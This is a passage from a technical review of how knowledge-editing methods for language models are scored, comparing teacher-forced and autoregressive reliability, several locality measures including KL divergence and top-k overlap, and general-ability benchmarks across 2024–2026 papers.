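When the prompt differs from the one used for editing, autoregressive decoding lowers scores by 8 to 38 points. The edits are weaker on these prompts, so the models make more mistakes that feeding them the correct tokens would hide. Removing the length cut-off still lowers scores more than the change in decoding does for every method except GRACE. The cut-off therefore often inflates a score more than the fed tokens do, even though critics mostly blame teacher forcing.

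The exact sizes are less certain. The final row uses the same settings as WILD, so it should roughly match the Llama-3-8b results in the main experiment. But ROME scored 69.1% in the main experiment and 55.6% in this one, a gap far too large to come from sampling 3,000 records. Some other detail must have differed between the two experiments, so comparisons within each table are more reliable than comparisons between them.

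### After 1,000 edits in a row

For the lifelong test, Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 QAEdit edits one at a time and scored the final model. They chose questions that all three unedited models had answered wrongly.

| Method | Llama-2-7b-chat, usual → WILD | Mistral-7b, usual → WILD | Llama-3-8b, usual → WILD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 97.3% → 53.1% | 96.0% → 45.4% | 92.5% → 22.9% |
| MEND | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | not run |
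| ROME | 11.4% → 0.1% | 5.9% → 0.1% | 3.4% → 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 5.7% → 0.2% | 5.8% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GRACE | 37.0% → 1.5% | 41.6% → 1.8% | 36.8% → 2.2% |
| WISE | 80.2% → 19.5% | 73.5% → 6.0% | 52.6% → 7.2% |

Teacher-forced scoring was enough to show that ROME, MEMIT and MEND had failed, as they had by any measure. A very low teacher-forced score is good evidence of failure, since the share of completely correct answers can't exceed it under the same prompt. High scores, however, are unreliable. Under teacher forcing, WISE appeared to keep 80% of its edits on Llama-2-7b-chat, but it produced acceptable answers for fewer than 20%.

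FT-M was clearly the best, averaging 40.5% across the three models. Yang and colleagues suggest that it performs better because it trains the current model at every step, while MEND, ROME and MEMIT rely on information from the original model. FT-M's advantage wasn't consistent. On Llama-3-8b, its reliability after 1,000 ZsRE edits fell from 87.9% to 1.3% under WILD, and it also failed to preserve most answers to unrelated questions.

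Yang and colleagues give 9.3% as the average across all methods except FT-M, but that figure matches the average with FT-M included. Without FT-M, the results in the table average about 3%. The other five methods were therefore even less useful after 1,000 edits than the paper's text suggests.

GRACE scored slightly higher on reworded questions than on the ones it had been edited with (7.8% against 2.2% on Llama-3-8b). The original model answers any question that GRACE doesn't match to a stored edit, and it is sometimes right. When there is a match, the stored edit probably starts an answer that then runs on and fails.

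GRACE's results also show that papers differ in more than scoring. Yang and colleagues found 26.4% reliability for GRACE after 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8b, even with teacher forcing. Eskandar and colleagues report 100% after the same number of ZsRE edits to the instruction-tuned version of that model. Scoring could hardly account for a gap that wide, so the two teams' versions of GRACE, or their settings, must have differed.

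### Is WILD too strict?

A user who asks about the Nobel Prize may not mind if the model names Röntgen and then adds where he was born. WILD partly allows for this by instructing its judge to accept a full sentence that contains the important information and doesn't contradict the target. But the judge is also explicitly told to reject repetition, so a correct name given twice counts as wrong. Yang and colleagues don't say how much of the drop in scores comes from repetition and how much from false statements. This matters because a developer can remove repetition with a simple filter, but fixing a false statement requires a better edit.

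This objection applies more strongly to the bare-question results. Llama-3-8b is a base model, trained to continue text rather than to answer and stop, so it may run on after a bare question even without editing. FT-M's 20.2% partly measures that tendency. The results with the instruction are fairer. The unedited Llama-3-8b answered about 46% of the QAEdit questions correctly, presumably with the same prompt and judge, so it could finish an answer properly in that format. Even with the instruction, natural stopping lowered the scores of FT-M, ROME and MEMIT by 18 to 23 points.

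Ending answers at a full stop could also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Applied literally, the rule would cut "J. R. R. Tolkien" to "J." Anyone using WILD should check how the software handles such names.

LLM judges make mistakes, but the controlled tests suggest that these errors aren't the main cause of the fall in scores. With answers cut at the target's length, the judge gave ROME 95.4%, and exact matching gave it 90.3%. The judge was no stricter than exact matching for any method. The score fell sharply only when the judge's input included the rest of the output. The judge might still mark long, rambling answers less accurately than short ones, so a tester should check a sample of its decisions by hand.

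The study's age is a bigger limitation. It didn't include AlphaEdit, RLEdit or UltraEdit, which keep working over far longer sequences of edits than ROME or MEMIT, so its result of 3% to 10% after 1,000 edits is weak evidence of how they would perform. Its finding about scoring does seem to apply to newer methods, since UltraEdit's scores fell sharply when its own developers used an LLM judge.

### Both kinds of scoring for AlphaEdit and GLIME

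Jung and colleagues published the most useful recent comparison in September 2026, testing seven methods with both teacher forcing and autoregressive decoding. One of the seven is their own editor, GLIME, which trains the model on each new answer together with a few earlier edits. At the same time, it trains the model to prefer the better of two replies to an unrelated question, which helps preserve the model's general writing ability. GLIME also blocks weight changes in directions that earlier edits used.

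They ran the edits in sequence, using 743 ZsRE records and a corrected version of MQuAKE, a dataset for testing whether models can reason with edited facts. These are the reliability scores for the two best methods:

| Model and dataset | AlphaEdit, teacher forcing | AlphaEdit, autoregressive | GLIME, teacher forcing | GLIME, autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, MQuAKE | 91.2% | 60.4% | 93.7% | 83.0% |
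| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, ZsRE | 88.2% | 53.8% | 91.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MQuAKE | 98.6% | 20.1% | 95.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ZsRE | 98.4% | 35.4% | 94.8% | 41.7% |

With Qwen, AlphaEdit scores highest on both datasets under teacher forcing, but GLIME scores highest under autoregressive decoding. The older methods also score lower under autoregressive decoding. On ZsRE with LLaMA, WISE drops from 37.9% to 7.3% and GRACE from 37.8% to 2.1%.

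These figures don't isolate the effect of decoding, because the prompt and the scoring rule changed too. For the autoregressive test, Jung and colleagues put each question into a question-and-answer prompt and the model's official chat format, although they had made the edits with plain text. They let the model write up to 16 tokens and counted the answer as correct if the target appeared anywhere in it.

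AlphaEdit's score on MQuAKE with Qwen fell from 98.6% with teacher forcing to 20.1% without it, and most of that drop must be due to the new prompt. With the same prompt, a teacher-forced score of 98.6% implies that at least 91% of the answers would have been completely correct, even if every target had six tokens, and the more lenient marking could only have raised that figure. AlphaEdit also did better on reworded questions (38.9%) than on the original edit prompts, which are unfinished sentences and look odd in a chat format. This is still a failure for someone deploying a chat model, but the edit is failing to carry over to the chat format rather than failing partway through an answer.

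In one of the paper's examples of this, the edit made the film director Frank R. Strayer a citizen of Canada. After 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit's model replied that it had no information about him, while GLIME's answered "Canada".

The model edited with WISE answered the same prompt by repeating "Canada", and gave the same reply when asked who founded the Tudor dynasty. Jung and colleagues describe this as a failure, but a rule that only checks for the target would count the first answer as correct. WILD's judge would reject it for repetition. Such lenient marking also explains how a few badly damaged models scored higher with autoregressive decoding than with teacher forcing. On MQuAKE with LLaMA, for example, R-ROME scored 2.6% with teacher forcing and 7.4% with autoregressive decoding.

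Jung and colleagues checked their own method, GLIME, by having GPT-4o judge LLaMA's answers on MQuAKE. GLIME's reliability was 77.5%, compared with 83.0% when they only checked whether the answer contained the target and 93.7% with teacher forcing. Most of the answers that contained the target were therefore real answers, though the judge's instructions, unlike WILD's, didn't mention repetition.

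For its fine-tuning baseline, the comparison uses FT-L instead of FT-M, the strongest method in Yang and colleagues' sequential test. FT-L is an older version whose training objective, according to Yang and colleagues, differs from that of ordinary fine-tuning. Its score of 3.5% on MQuAKE with LLaMA is therefore no evidence that GLIME would beat properly configured fine-tuning.

### What other 2026 papers use

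More than a year after Yang and colleagues published their findings, some papers still use teacher forcing, and those that have dropped it may keep other parts of the old scoring.

| Paper | Where earlier answer tokens come from | Where the answer ends | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues (GLIME), main test | the model | after at most 16 tokens | the target appears in the output |
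| Fang and colleagues (HoReN) | the model | at the target's length | share of matching tokens |
| Eskandar and colleagues (LOKI) | probably the target | probably at the target's length | a whole-answer match, according to the formula |
| Liu and colleagues (batch-equivalent editing) | the definition leaves this open | the definition leaves this open | the target has the highest probability |

HoReN's scoring fixes only part of the problem, because Fang and colleagues keep the length cut-off and the partial credit. In Yang and colleagues' controlled test with the bare question, ROME scored 96.7% and GRACE 99.6% with this combination, almost as high as with full teacher forcing.

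Fang and colleagues report that HoReN's reliability, generality and locality all stay above 89% after 50,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B. Their scoring shows that HoReN can begin the right answer after a very long sequence of edits, but not whether the model then stops. GRACE, on which HoReN is modelled, lost 69 points in the controlled test when the model had to end its own answers. HoReN may do better, but testing this would require a run with natural stopping.

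The LOKI paper defines reliability as a whole-answer match, which is a strict test if the model writes the answer itself, but the paper's results suggest that it used teacher forcing instead. GRACE's generality, its score on reworded questions, can indicate which method a paper used, because GRACE recognises so few rewordings that the score mostly reflects the unedited model. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, Eskandar and colleagues report 37% generality for GRACE, while Fang and colleagues report 2% with autoregressive decoding. On LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Jung and colleagues got 31% with teacher forcing and 1% without.

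The LOKI figure fits the teacher-forced pattern, and a score that high is hard to explain otherwise. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the same table gives GRACE only 2% on Mistral-7B, and differences in GRACE's settings could affect the comparison. LOKI's own reliability of 91% on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct is best read as a teacher-forced score until someone checks it by running the published code.

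Liu and colleagues, in their November 2026 paper on sequential editing, count an edit as successful if the model gives the target the highest probability. Their new version of MEMIT edits one fact at a time but is designed to reach the same weights as editing all the facts in one batch. After 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B, it scored 91.3% on CounterFact and 90.9% on ZsRE. Earlier versions of MEMIT do much worse, collapsing long before 10,000 edits under any scoring. But a model can give the target the highest probability and still fail to finish the answer properly, so the edited model may state a much smaller share of those 10,000 facts correctly in a normal reply.

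## Scoring whether unrelated answers stayed the same

Suppose an unedited model correctly answers 30 of 100 questions unrelated to the edits. After editing, ten of those 30 answers become wrong and ten of the other 70 become right. The model still scores 30%, although at least 20 of its answers have changed. Some papers would report this as perfect locality and others as 80% or less, because "locality" (or "specificity") can refer to at least three different tests.

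### Three tests called locality

Let x₁, …, x_M be the unrelated prompts, f₀ the unedited model and f_N the model after N edits.

The reference score compares the edited model's answer with the answer r given in the dataset:

Reference score = (1/M) Σ m(rᵢ, f_N(xᵢ))

The function m scores a single answer, as it does for reliability.

The preference score applies to neighbouring prompts, such as Kobe Bryant's sport after an edit that changed Michael Jordan's from basketball to tennis. It checks whether the edit's new answer has spread to the neighbour:

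Preference score = (1/M) Σ sᵢ, where sᵢ = 1 if P_N(old | xᵢ) > P_N(new | xᵢ), and 0 otherwise

The agreement score compares the edited model with the unedited one, token by token:

Agreement score = (1/M) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = 1 if f_N and f₀ predict the same token at position j, and 0 otherwise

Here Lᵢ is the number of tokens in the answer. An unedited model scores 100% for agreement by definition, but its scores on the other two tests must be measured.

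The tests give different results for the same behaviour. In this invented example, the question is which sport Kobe Bryant plays, and "tennis" is more probable than "basketball" only in the last row:

| Unedited model | Edited model | Reference | Preference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | football | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| football | football | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| football | basketball | 1 | 1 | 0 |
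| basketball | tennis | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gu and colleagues use the reference score to evaluate UltraEdit, following the papers on MEMIT, AlphaEdit and RLEdit. They describe it as checking that the model's prediction still matches its "original label". That label comes from the dataset, so the score doesn't measure agreement with the unedited model's answers, and their unedited models score far below 100%. Papers that use CounterFact usually report the preference score, which Meng and colleagues introduced.

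De Cao and colleagues proposed an early form of agreement, which compared answers before and after the edit. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the agreement formula above to test a fine-tuning method of the same name. The HoReN paper (Fang and colleagues) also defines the goal as returning the unedited model's output on unrelated prompts.

An editor can appear to improve a model on one test and damage it on another. On ZsRE with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, UltraEdit's reference score rose from 38.9% before editing to 49.5% after 20,000 edits, an apparent improvement. Jeong and colleagues measured agreement with the same editor, dataset and model, and it fell from 100% to 35.2% after only 3,000 edits. Their run also had much lower reliability than Gu and colleagues' (63% against 90%), so different settings may account for some of the drop. But Fang and colleagues report 54% locality for UltraEdit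 after 1,000 edits, which also indicates a large loss.

Agreement has its own weakness when testers combine it with teacher forcing, as Jeong and colleagues do. Once both models have "Massachusetts" from the reference answer, they are likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was, so they can agree on most of an answer that neither would have started on its own.

### What an unedited model scores

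Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, examined the reference and preference scores before any editing. They sampled 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions and let unedited LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct answer them. Another model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each answer agreed with the dataset's. Liu and colleagues then applied the usual scoring to the two groups separately:

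| Unedited model's own answer | Share of questions | Whole-answer match | Token match, teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| agrees with the reference | 33% | 0.5% | 40.6% |
| does not agree | 67% | 0.0% | 37.6% |

Two thirds of the questions therefore test whether editing preserves knowledge that the model doesn't have. Teacher-forced scores are also only three points apart between the questions the model can answer and those it can't. Because the score barely depends on whether the model knows the answer, it is unlikely to show whether editing has destroyed that knowledge.

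Whole-answer matching errs in the opposite direction, marking nearly everything wrong, including answers that the judge accepted. One reason is that a correct answer can be worded in several ways, such as "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". An instruction-tuned model also probably rarely begins its reply with the bare name that ZsRE gives as the answer.

The preference score is somewhat more informative. On a version of CounterFact, the judge accepted the unedited model's answer for 51% of the neighbouring prompts. The model preferred the old answer on 97.6% of the prompts where the judge accepted its answer and on 81.2% of those where the judge rejected it. This gap is 16 points rather than three, but a model can evidently pass most of these comparisons without giving the right answer.

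### KL divergence and top-k overlap

Liu and colleagues propose measuring the change directly by giving the original and edited models the same unrelated prompt and comparing their probabilities for the next token. This comparison doesn't use a reference answer, so feeding the model tokens from one can't raise the score.

One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions:

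KL = Σ P₀(v) × ln(P₀(v) / P_N(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. P₀ is the token's probability in the unedited model, and P_N is its probability in the edited one. KL is zero if the distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

The other measure, top-k overlap, is easier to interpret. The tester lists the k most probable next tokens for each model and calculates what share of them appear on both lists:

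Top-k overlap = (number of tokens on both lists) / k

Top-1 overlap is the share of prompts on which the most probable next token stays the same after editing. Top-k overlap with a larger k also detects changes in the other highly ranked tokens, but it ignores their order and exact probabilities.

An invented example with four possible tokens shows what these measures add. The prompt is "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of":

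| Next token | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| football | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| baseball | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| tennis | 0.04 | 0.40 |

The edited model passes the reference, preference and agreement tests, because "basketball" is still the most probable answer. But "tennis" has become ten times as probable, and a few more edits like this could put it first. KL is

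0.80 × ln(0.80/0.45) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.10) + 0.06 × ln(0.06/0.05) + 0.04 × ln(0.04/0.40) ≈ 0.38

Top-1 overlap is still 100%, but top-2 overlap has fallen to 50% because "tennis" has replaced "football" in second place. In a lifelong test, these measures could reveal damage before it appears in the usual scores.

### Changing how strongly MEMIT protects other facts

To find out which scores detect damage, Liu and colleagues varied a setting in MEMIT that controls how much protection unrelated facts receive. MEMIT chooses the weight change Δ that minimises

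Σ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The first sum covers the facts to be edited, and gets smaller as the layer's output for each key kᵢ approaches the desired output mᵢ. The second covers a sample of other knowledge and penalises any change to the layer's output for it. A larger λ therefore protects this other knowledge more. The usual value is 15,000, and the values in the experiment ranged from 150 to 1.5 million, with 2,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct in each run.

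| λ | ZsRE, reference score | ZsRE, top-1 overlap | ZsRE, KL | CounterFact, preference score | CounterFact, top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 38.5% | 100% | 0 | 89.3% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 39.4% | 82.6% | 0.05 | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| 150,000 | 42.2% | 56.0% | 0.45 | 89.2% | 86.5% |
| 15,000 | 43.4% | 43.6% | 0.66 | 87.7% | 76.8% |
| 1,500 | 43.1% | 38.4% | 0.76 | 87.2% | 74.3% |
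| 150 | 42.9% | 29.4% | 1.03 | 87.1% | 74.1% |

Reducing the protection by a factor of 10,000 cut top-1 overlap on ZsRE from 82.6% to 29.4%, but the teacher-forced reference score stayed within four points and was higher after every run than before editing. Someone reading only that score would conclude that protection makes no difference and that editing 2,000 facts slightly improves the model's knowledge of others.

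The case against the preference score is weaker. On LLaMA, it ranked the settings in nearly the right order, though its values varied by less than three points. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 85.5% to 68.5% as protection decreased, and it ranked the settings in the same order as the penalty. The paper's main text concentrates on LLaMA, where the score looks least useful. Considerable change can therefore occur while the preference score hardly moves, but a drop of 15 or 20 points is good evidence of damage.

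The new measures didn't work perfectly either. On ZsRE with Qwen, KL divergence rose to 5.02 at λ = 1,500 and then fell to 4.76 with even less protection, even though top-1 overlap kept falling.

### How the rankings change

Liu and colleagues then compared ten editors. The reference score on ZsRE and top-1 overlap put several of them in nearly opposite orders. These are the results for six of the editors on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct:

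| Editor | Reliability | Reference score | Top-1 overlap | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 38.1% | 38.6% | 100% | 0 |
| AdaEdit | 92.7% | 48.0% | 13.8% | 2.19 |
| PMET | 93.2% | 47.8% | 13.1% | 2.29 |
| AlphaEdit | 90.8% | 45.3% | 32.6% | 0.92 |
| MEMIT | 92.3% | 43.3% | 46.0% | 0.59 |
| WISE | 40.6% | 39.3% | 53.1% | 1.75 |
| RLEdit | 71.0% | 36.7% | 1.7% | 3.51 |

AdaEdit and PMET, two locate-then-edit methods related to MEMIT, have the best reference scores of the ten editors but rank eighth and ninth for top-1 overlap. RLEdit's reference score is only two points below the unedited model's, even though the most probable next token changed on more than 98% of the prompts. RLEdit normally learns from sequences of edits, so a single batch of 2,000 may not be a fair test of it, but the result still shows that the reference score can stay almost the same when most of the model's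 top predictions change.

The difference matters for AlphaEdit because its main claimed advantage is that it leaves other knowledge unchanged. On CounterFact, its preference score was 0.5 points below MEMIT's (87.2% against 87.7%), but its top-1 overlap was 5.6 points lower (71.2% against 76.8%). Liu and colleagues explain that AlphaEdit's projection protects other facts only approximately.

They also argue that a good locality measure should rank editors similarly on different datasets. They tested this with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. On LLaMA, τ between CounterFact and ZsRE was 0.97 for top-1 overlap, 0.75 for KL, 0.28 for whole-answer matching and −0.09 for the usual scores.

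That last figure is less damning than it looks, because it compares the preference score on CounterFact with the teacher-forced reference score on ZsRE, and two different tests can disagree even if each is consistent. Top-1 overlap was also less stable on the other models, with a τ of 0.73 on Qwen and 0.47 on the much older GPT2-XL. The new measures sometimes disagree with each other. On ZsRE, WISE ranks first for top-1 overlap but seventh for KL, so a tester should report both measures.

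### What the next token can miss

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that looking only at the token after the prompt doesn't capture everything about a generated answer. A model may start correctly and then state something false, which neither KL nor top-k overlap would detect.

Top-1 overlap can also fall when the model's knowledge hasn't changed. Suppose the unedited model replies "The actor was Hugo Weaving" and the edited one replies "Hugo Weaving". The answer is the same, but the most probable first token has changed from "The" to "Hugo", so top-1 overlap is zero. This probably affects the ZsRE results, because the unedited model almost never started with the reference answer, even when it knew the fact. Some of the fall to 29.4% may therefore reflect a change in answering style. CounterFact's prompts are unfinished statements, so the next token is more often the answer itself. A fall in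 top-1 overlap on CounterFact is therefore better evidence that knowledge has changed, and that fall was much smaller.

They also admit that the strength of MEMIT's penalty doesn't fully determine how much other knowledge survives. They used the penalty to judge the new measures, but both are about distance from the original model, so some agreement was to be expected. The experiment shows that KL and top-k overlap detect drift, but not that users would notice or mind it. A study comparing the measures with people's judgements of complete answers would be more convincing.

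### One batch instead of a sequence

The main limitation for lifelong editing is that Liu and colleagues made all 2,000 edits in a single update, so the paper's locality figures don't show what happens over a long run. They deliberately avoided a sequence of updates. Each update in a sequence changes the internal states that represent the knowledge to be preserved, but editing methods usually keep using the states they computed at the start. The resulting error would have made the effect of λ harder to isolate, so a single update makes sense for testing a measure.

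Jeong and colleagues' results suggest that a sequence does far more damage. They applied 3,000 CounterFact edits to the same LLaMA model, with AlphaEdit working in batches of 100. Only 1.3% of the edits had target answers longer than one token. If the unrelated answers are similarly short, the agreement score is almost the same as top-1 overlap, so the two papers are roughly comparable:

| AlphaEdit on CounterFact | Edits | Updates | Same most probable token | KL on unrelated prompts |
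|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2,000 | 1 | 71.2% | 0.63 |
| Jeong and colleagues | 3,000 | 30 | 15.8% | 4.81 |

The extra 1,000 edits alone could hardly explain such a large difference. The most likely cause is the number of updates, though the samples and the editor's settings may also have differed. Running the same 3,000 edits both ways with the same code would show whether the number of updates is responsible.

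KL and top-k overlap are practical for a sequence of edits because they require only one pass through the model for each prompt. The tester can save the unedited model's probabilities once and compare the edited model with them after every thousand edits. Every comparison should be with the original model, because comparing each version with the previous one could show only small changes even when they add up to a large one.

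### A locality score that rises

LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's score on UltraEditBench's unrelated questions rises with editing, from 27.24% to 68.73% after 20,000 UltraEdit edits and to 78.05% after 2 million.

Such a rise puts a limit on agreement. If a token prediction was wrong before editing and is right afterwards, it must have changed. So, for the same questions and the same scoring,

agreement ≤ 100% − |score after − score before|

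The rise of 41.5 points after 20,000 edits means that at most 58.5% of the predictions stayed the same. The true figure may be far lower, since a wrong prediction can change to another wrong one without affecting the score. Readers can apply this check to any published table that includes pre-edit scores.

UltraEditBench isn't the only dataset where this happened. These are UltraEdit's locality scores on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct:

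| Dataset | Before editing | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 38.9% | 49.5% after 20,000 edits | 46.7% after 100,000 |
| FEVER | 0.3% | 67.1% after 20,000 | 68.6% after 100,000 |
| WikiBigEdit | 38.9% | 48.5% after 17,000 | 52.3% after 500,000 |
| UltraEditBench | 27.2% | 68.7% after 20,000 | 78.1% after 2 million |

Gu and colleagues present the scores after editing as evidence that UltraEdit preserves unrelated knowledge, but the 2026 version of their paper doesn't explain why these scores are higher than those before editing. The cause is probably not specific to UltraEdit, because RLEdit also reached 65.6% on UltraEditBench with the same model. The explanations below are inferences from the published tables and examples.

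The edits probably taught the model the dataset's way of answering. Gu and colleagues print seven edit questions with the unedited model's output, which includes strings such as "Oliviergium" for Olivier Renard's citizenship and "Shician" for Shamsulanuar Nasarah's profession. These strings look like separate teacher-forced predictions joined together. The model first predicts the start of the person's name, presumably to begin a full sentence. It is then given the first part of the correct answer and completes it, so "Polit" leads to "ician".

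Six of the seven outputs start with the beginning of the subject's name, and the other starts with "The". If the model answered the unrelated questions the same way, it would have lost credit for the first token even when it knew the fact. After thousands of edits with short answers, it would start with the answer itself. The same cause probably explains both FEVER's pre-edit locality of 0.3% and its pre-edit reliability of almost zero.

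The model may also have learned which answers are common. The printed examples include "Politician" as a profession and "community" as a type of place in Delaware. If such answers recur in the dataset, an edited model could often answer correctly without any information about the person or place.

The third possibility is that the edits supplied the answers to some of the unrelated questions. The final scores fit this well:

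| Model | Locality before editing | Locality after 20,000 edits | Locality after 2 million | Generality after 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 22.2% | 64.0% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.1% | 67.3% | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 27.2% | 68.7% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.4% | 64.1% | 76.0% | 75.8% |

After 2 million edits, all four models did about as well on the unrelated questions as on rewordings of the edited ones. This would be expected if the unrelated questions asked about facts from other records, because the edits covered almost the whole dataset. The scores before editing also suggest this, because each model's score on the unrelated questions was within 0.4 points of its score on the edit questions.

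But overlap alone is a poor explanation for the rise over the first 20,000 edits. These edits make up only 1% of the dataset, so they would rarely include the answer to an unrelated question drawn at random from the other records. Unless the questions came from nearby records, answering style and common answers must account for most of the early rise. Overlap could then explain much of the later nine-point increase.

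Two easy tests could separate these causes. The first is to put a few short question-and-answer examples in the unedited model's prompt. If its score goes from 27% to around 60%, most of the early rise is due to style. The second is to remove every unrelated question whose fact also appears among the edits, then score the edited model again.

A rise in the number of unrelated questions answered correctly doesn't show that the editor left other knowledge alone, though a particular user may see it as an improvement. The model may have lost some correct answers while gaining a larger number. It is more useful to report four numbers: how many answers stayed right, stayed wrong, became right and became wrong. In the example of 100 questions, these would be 20, 60, 10 and 10. The 10 answers that became wrong are the harm that a locality test should find, but the total doesn't show them because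 it stays at 30.

### Perfect locality from edits that do little

GRACE has the opposite problem. Its locality is often 1.00, but the edits do very little beyond their exact prompts. Fang and colleagues report these results after 1,000 ZsRE edits:

| Model edited with GRACE | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
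| SEA-LION 32B | 0.43 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Unrelated prompts almost never match an entry in GRACE's codebook, but neither do rewordings of the edited prompts. On SEA-LION, a 32-billion-parameter model, more than half of the edits failed even on their own prompts, yet locality was perfect. GRACE's high reliability on the other two models depends on cutting answers off at the target's length, as the previous section explained.

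The measures that Liu and colleagues propose can also give a high score to an editing method that achieves almost nothing. In their CounterFact test on Qwen, WISE had by far the highest top-1 overlap, at 99.4%, but its reliability was 13.8%, compared with 13.7% for the unedited model.

Locality is therefore only worth comparing between editors whose edits work about equally well. Jeong and colleagues' method makes such a comparison easier. KLOD stops raising the probability of a new answer once it reaches a chosen threshold, normally 0.85. It also penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all the other tokens, and in the model's predictions within the edit prompt. Raising the threshold makes the edits stronger and the damage greater. These are the results for 3,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct:

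| Method | Generality | Locality (agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| KLOD, threshold 0.85 | 47.4% | 44.8% |
| KLOD, threshold 1.0 | 62.4% | 19.5% |
| LocFT-BF | 55.8% | 1.9% |
| OVERTONE | 58.1% | 1.8% |

LocFT-BF and OVERTONE are the two fine-tuning methods closest to KLOD. At the lower threshold, KLOD's better locality might be due to weaker edits, since its generality is also lower. At the higher threshold, KLOD beats both methods on locality and generality, which rules out that explanation. Even at the best locality score in the table, more than half of the predictions on unrelated prompts changed.

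These results come from an easier task than lifelong editing, although Jeong and colleagues call it sequential. KLOD, LocFT-BF and OVERTONE received all 3,000 edits in advance, and KLOD went through them 25 times in shuffled batches. Jeong and colleagues also tested AlphaEdit and UltraEdit, which had to make their edits cumulatively. The results are therefore good evidence that KLOD outperforms the fine-tuning methods LocFT-BF and OVERTONE, but not that it outperforms editors that handle corrections as they arrive.

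## Checking general ability and the handling of evidence

An edited model can do well on all the scores described so far and still lose most of its general ability. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, used AlphaEdit to make 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Edit success stayed at 1.00, and results on the neighbouring prompts looked normal. But accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, fell from 0.6275 to 0.2750, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among the four options.

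Unrelated questions miss this damage because they resemble the edits. Each is a short question about one fact, with a name as the answer. A model may still rank one name above another after losing the ability to do arithmetic or draw a conclusion from a paragraph. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, therefore tested edited models on world knowledge, arithmetic, commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension. Most methods did little harm to LLaMA-2-7B in the first 20 edits or so. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models they tested answered every input with an empty string or random characters.

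### The usual tests

Many editing papers use tasks from GLUE, a collection of short language tests, and add MMLU. Some also test mathematics, coding or instruction-following.

| Test | What the model has to do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | answer four-option exam questions | 25% |
| SST-2 | say whether a film review is positive or negative | about 50% |
| MRPC | say whether two sentences mean the same | about 50% |
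| CoLA | say whether a sentence is acceptable English | about 50% |
| NLI | say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | about 33% |
| GSM8K | solve school mathematics problems in several steps | close to 0% |
| HumanEval, MBPP | write short programs | close to 0% |
| IFEval | follow explicit instructions, such as a word limit | depends on the instruction |

*Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* combines five GLUE tasks with MMLU, GSM8K and both coding tests. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses MMLU, GSM8K, IFEval and two other question sets after 3,000 edits. Both selections are better than GLUE alone because a GLUE task needs only a one-word answer, while a calculation or program fails if any step is wrong.

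*ManiEdit* (2026) tracks Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through 500 edits based on free text. With two earlier methods, AnyEdit and RECT, accuracy on SST-2, CoLA and MRPC was near zero after only 100 edits. Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the edited models had probably stopped giving either of the two permitted answers.

F1, which many of these papers report instead of accuracy, can be high even when a model fails at the task. It combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true "yes" cases that the model answers "yes" to. If two thirds of the sentence pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.80.

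An average score can hide a large decline on one task. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports that its method kept over 96% of the model's mean F1 on six tasks after 5,000 edits, but that the score fell more on MRPC than on the others. If six tasks start with equal scores and five don't change, a 4% fall in the mean corresponds to a 24% fall on the sixth.

### UltraEdit after 20,000 edits

Gu and colleagues tested LLaMA-3 on SST, MMLU, MRPC and NLI over 20,000 ZsRE edits. With UltraEdit, the model stayed close to its original scores on all four. AlphaEdit and fine-tuning caused clear declines on all four, WISE was fairly stable, and RLEdit caused declines mainly on NLI. Ma and colleagues extended the test to 30,000 edits with five GLUE tasks, and UltraEdit, RLEdit and their own StableEdit all largely preserved the model's performance.

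This is good evidence that UltraEdit avoids the early collapse seen with older methods. But 30,000 edits is only 1.5% of UltraEdit's longest run, and none of these tasks requires the model to write a calculation, a program or a paragraph. Whether a model can still write these after 2 million edits is unknown.

### Perplexity as an early warning

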